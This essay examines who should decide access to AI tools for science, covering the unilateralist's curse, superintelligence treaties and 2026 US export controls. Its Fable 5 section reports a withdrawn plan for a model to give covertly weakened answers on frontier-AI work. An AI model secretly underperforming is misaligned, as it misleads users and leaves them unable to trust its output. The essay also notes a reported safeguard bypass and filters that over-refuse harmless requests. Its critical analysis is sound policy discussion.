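Even careful and well-meaning people can make a bad collective decision if any one of them can act alone. Suppose five developers each have to decide whether to release a model that is in fact dangerous. Each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging the release safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them releases it is:

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41

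The chance of release is therefore 41 percent, even though each developer is right 90 percent of the time. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that this problem can arise without greed or bias, because the most optimistic person decides for everyone, and the most optimistic estimate is likely to be further from the truth when more people are involved. One of its examples is the magazine *The Progressive*, which published the design of the hydrogen bomb after several governments had each chosen to keep it secret.

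The risk is much lower if a majority has to agree.

| Developers | Chance of a mistaken release if any one can release | Chance if a majority must agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 27% | 2.8% |
| 5 | 41% | 0.9% |
| 9 | 61% | 0.1% |

These figures depend heavily on the developers making mistakes independently. If all five relied on the same flawed safety test, they would be wrong together 10 percent of the time, and a vote would not help.

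The curse also applies in reverse when any one party can veto something good. Suppose a virologist needs approval from a university, an AI company and a government, and each wrongly rejects 10 percent of honest applicants. If the mistakes are independent, 27 percent of honest applicants will be rejected by at least one of them. Each additional reviewer adds another chance of excluding someone by mistake, even though it makes the system look more careful.

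Bostrom and colleagues propose a *principle of conformity*, which says that people in this position should become less willing to act alone. They could share their evidence, demand a larger expected benefit before acting, or defer to a group decision. In one of their models, the benefit an agent should require before acting nearly doubles when the number of agents rises from two to four.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that history does not support the principle, as Bostrom and colleagues concede. Much progress has come from people who ignored the majority. This is a strong objection to making every scientist seek permission, since others can correct most scientific mistakes. It is a much weaker objection to requiring permission for a release that nobody can take back, such as putting a dangerous open-weight model online.

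### Fable 5's hidden limits

Companies currently make most decisions about what AI systems will help with, including building more AI. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it was open about the model's filters for biology and cybersecurity. But a paragraph in the 319-page system card, which covers the model's safety and abilities, described another limit that users would not see.

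This limit applied to work on the most advanced language models, such as designing specialized AI chips or building the systems that train a model on large amounts of text. Fable 5 would still answer such requests, but Anthropic would make the answers less useful without telling the user. The company planned to do this by altering the user's request, adjusting the model's internal activity as it answered, or making small changes to its trained parameters. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) believed this was the first time Anthropic had announced such silent interventions.

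Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organizations. The effect on those organizations could still be large. If they used Fable 5 about as much as the average customer, the limits would affect at least 30 percent of their requests. AI developers probably use Fable 5 far more than average, which would make the share smaller.

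Researchers noticed the paragraph within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the critics included AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, called the plan "appalling" and anti-science. Behnam Neyshabur, the former Anthropic scientist, argued that concentrating these abilities in a few companies slows science.

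Anthropic backed down the next day. A spokesperson said the company had "made the wrong tradeoff" and apologized. Flagged requests would now go to Claude Opus 4.8, and users would see the switch. Programmers who used Fable 5 through their own software would receive a reason for any refusal. By June 11 Anthropic had revised the system card to match.

Willison (2026) reproduces Anthropic's explanation for making the safeguard invisible in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. Anthropic said that users can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so making it robust takes time, while an invisible one could be narrower, with very few false positives, and ready sooner. It warned that the visible version might block more harmless requests. Anthropic kept the restriction, which Willison wanted it to drop.

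### Restriction, secrecy and self-interest

Critics often made three complaints at once, but each needs a different answer.

Anthropic said it withheld the help because other developers might build equally dangerous systems without equally good safeguards, though it admitted it was uncertain how severe this risk was. A better way to train models, like a finding about bird flu, is several steps away from any harm.

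Jeremy Howard, who leads the nonprofit research group Fast.ai, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for its own frontier research, so the frontier would keep advancing and Anthropic's lead would grow. He proposed the opposite rule, under which the company with the best model may not use it to advance the frontier but everyone else may (quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*). Like Anthropic's rule, his would not slow everyone. It would restrain the leader but help less cautious developers catch up, which is what Anthropic says it fears.

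The restriction could also hinder safety research. O'Brien and colleagues had to train language models from scratch to test whether filtering hazardous biology out of the training data works. Such a study involves building the kind of training system that Anthropic's classifiers are meant to detect, though Anthropic says the classifiers should not affect the vast majority of AI research.

A scientist who is openly refused can ask another model or apply for access, but one who gets a deliberately weakened answer may believe it, abandon a good idea and publish the failure. Anthropic's policy of secretly weakening some answers also gave researchers a reason to doubt the rest, because nobody outside the company could tell which ones it had weakened. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert accepted Anthropic's right to use visible filters, but called a model that secretly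 becomes less capable "categorically misaligned".

The secrecy is harder to defend because Anthropic's own safety assessment lists a model undermining research at other AI developers as a risk to consider. Anthropic was right to treat this as dangerous when a model does it unprompted, and users have a similar complaint when the company arranges it. Secrecy can be justified where disclosure would reveal a hazard, such as details of a dangerous pathogen, but telling someone that a model will not help design a chip reveals almost nothing.

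Anthropic has an interest in hindering rivals. Its terms of service already barred customers from using Claude to build competing models, and it had confidentially filed to go public earlier that month. The revised system card still calls the limits "competitive use safeguards" in one heading. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that the episode strengthened the argument that AI safety is hype to justify monopoly.

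Mowshowitz replies in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic had legitimate reasons not to help others build frontier models, even if those reasons were partly competitive. He is right that companies do not normally have to help their competitors, but a company that profits from a restriction should not be the only judge of whether safety requires it. Outsiders would have more reason to believe the safety argument if Anthropic accepted a similar limit on its own research.

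### Treaties that would restrict AI research

Some proposals would bind every developer, including the leading ones. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty meant to prevent anyone from building AI that far surpasses humans until it is safe to do so. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and Scher and colleagues expect most other countries to join.

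The treaty would ban training an AI model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for training runs above 10²². DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the treaty would forbid training another model on that scale. People could keep using existing models. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 high-end AI chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside a monitored facility.

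Limits on chips would not be enough, because researchers keep finding ways to get better models from the same amount of computing. The draft therefore also bans some research on AI algorithms, which would close certain questions to everyone.

The main argument for the treaty is that superhuman AI could cause human extinction and nobody yet knows how to make it reliably safe. In a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, 38 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI outperformed people at every task. A treaty would also address the unilateralist's curse, because one cautious country cannot stop the others. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

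They concede that the treaty would have serious drawbacks. The world would forgo useful AI, American companies would lose their lead, inspections might leak secrets, and some governments might abuse their new powers. Gardiner's precautionary rule supports the treaty less than it supports a ban on mirror bacteria, because more capable AI might speed up medicine and much else. Someone who considers extinction a realistic possibility could still accept losing those benefits, but would need a stronger argument than precaution alone.

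Enforcement would be intrusive. Scher lists 28 possible tools, including search warrants, sting operations, lie detectors, monitoring software on researchers' computers and government review of papers before publication. Some have precedents, such as the inspectors who work full-time at American nuclear power plants. Penalties could include prison. Enforcement would most affect a relatively small group, perhaps tens of thousands of researchers, but many more people would have to wonder whether their work was legal.

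A long halt could also be hard to end. Researchers may need to experiment on more capable models to learn how to make them safe, and the treaty would prevent some of those experiments. It would then matter a great deal who decides when AI is safe enough to resume. The draft gives control to a council whose only members at first would be the United States and China. That might be practical, since they lead the field, but most of the people affected would have no vote.

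### The June 2026 export controls

Governments have already intervened in who can use AI models. On June 12, three days after Fable 5's launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including the company's foreign employees. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented. Anthropic could not check users' nationalities, so it shut off both models for everyone.

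Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order cited national security but gave no details. Officials had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had got past some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same software flaws, so the bypass gave attackers nothing new. In effect, the company argued that officials had looked at the total risk instead of the added risk.

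On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a selected group of American users. The group included more than 100 companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier that the company trained in the meantime, which blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also interrupted harmless programming work more often. The company also promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable models and to share information about misuse.

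A government can require every company to follow the same rule, and voters can eventually remove the people who made it. Leaving each company to decide has neither advantage. But this order applied to one company, took effect immediately and did not explain the danger. The government was in a separate dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. This doesn't show that the order was retaliation, but without published reasons, outsiders could not easily rule that out, just as they could not tell how far competition had motivated Anthropic's hidden limits.

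Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a law that sets out a transparent and fair process. The company has an interest in avoiding another sudden shutdown, though its critics would benefit from the same process. Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* concluded that the US has no set procedure for approving advanced models.

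### Government approval of biologists

The June approvals also show how a government could come to choose which scientists get the best tools. The first organizations to regain Mythos 5 operate and defend critical infrastructure, according to GovConWire. This priority made sense for a model that can find software flaws, but it gave a university virologist no obvious way to qualify. ERP Today's *Anthropic’s Ban Lift and Claude Science Launch Test the New Rules* reported that Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organizations even after the controls ended.

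Anthropic later developed its verification program for biologists with the US government. An intelligence agency may know something a company doesn't, such as that a respectable institute is a front for a weapons program. But officials could also favor politically loyal universities or punish a scientist who criticizes them. It would be safer if officials warned of specific threats, an independent body decided on applications, and rejected scientists could respond to whatever evidence the government can disclose.

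### Scientists in other countries

The June 12 order covered foreigners living in the United States as well as those abroad. Many American laboratories depend on foreign researchers, so two colleagues at the same bench could have had different rights to use the same model. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality.

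Anthropic's ordinary regional blocks depend mainly on where someone is, so along with a hostile government's weapons laboratories, they shut out cancer researchers and vaccine developers, most of whom have no influence over that government.

Scientists abroad also have little say in the rules. They cannot vote in American elections, and when the controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked to ensure that Fable aligned with US interests. A Lassa fever vaccine would mostly benefit West Africans, who might reasonably weigh its risks and benefits differently than Americans do. Kitcher's ideal would give West Africans representation because the decision affects them.

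Excluded scientists will often use Chinese models instead, as the Lassa researcher did. Over time, this might divide researchers into groups that use different tools and share less with one another. That would weaken the cooperation that Polanyi thought made science work.

### What a fair procedure would need

No single authority has the knowledge, independence and accountability to make these decisions. A fair procedure could let scientists assess the hazard, representatives of the public decide how much risk is acceptable, governments set common rules and companies apply them. Parts of such a procedure already exist.

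| Requirement | What exists |
|---|---|
| Published rules | Partly. Companies publish the broad topics they restrict and who may apply for access, but less about exactly where they draw the line. |
| Notice and reasons | Partly. Fable 5 now tells users when it switches models, but naming a category does not explain the danger. The June 12 order gave no specific reasons. |
| Appeal | Mostly missing. A scientist can apply for verified access, but the company that imposed the restriction judges the application. |
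| Outside review | Partly. SecureBio and government institutes test safeguards, and BioTIER also counts harmless questions that models refuse. These groups cannot overturn a refusal. |
| Rules that bind the decision-maker | Missing for AI research. Anthropic limits other developers' use of Fable 5 but not its own. |
| A voice for the people affected | Mostly missing, especially for people outside the United States. |
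| Regular reconsideration | Partly. Anthropic revised its biology filter within two months, but no rule required it to. |

Full public deliberation about every filter would be slow, and publishing a filter's exact rules could help people evade it. An appeals process would be faster and reveal less. A body like IBBIS, which already decides who may see the data on AI-designed toxins, could hear from scientists whose projects a company had blocked and answer within, say, two weeks. It could examine sensitive details privately and publish only how often it sided with the scientist. If it sided with scientists in most virology cases, the company would know that its filter was too broad.
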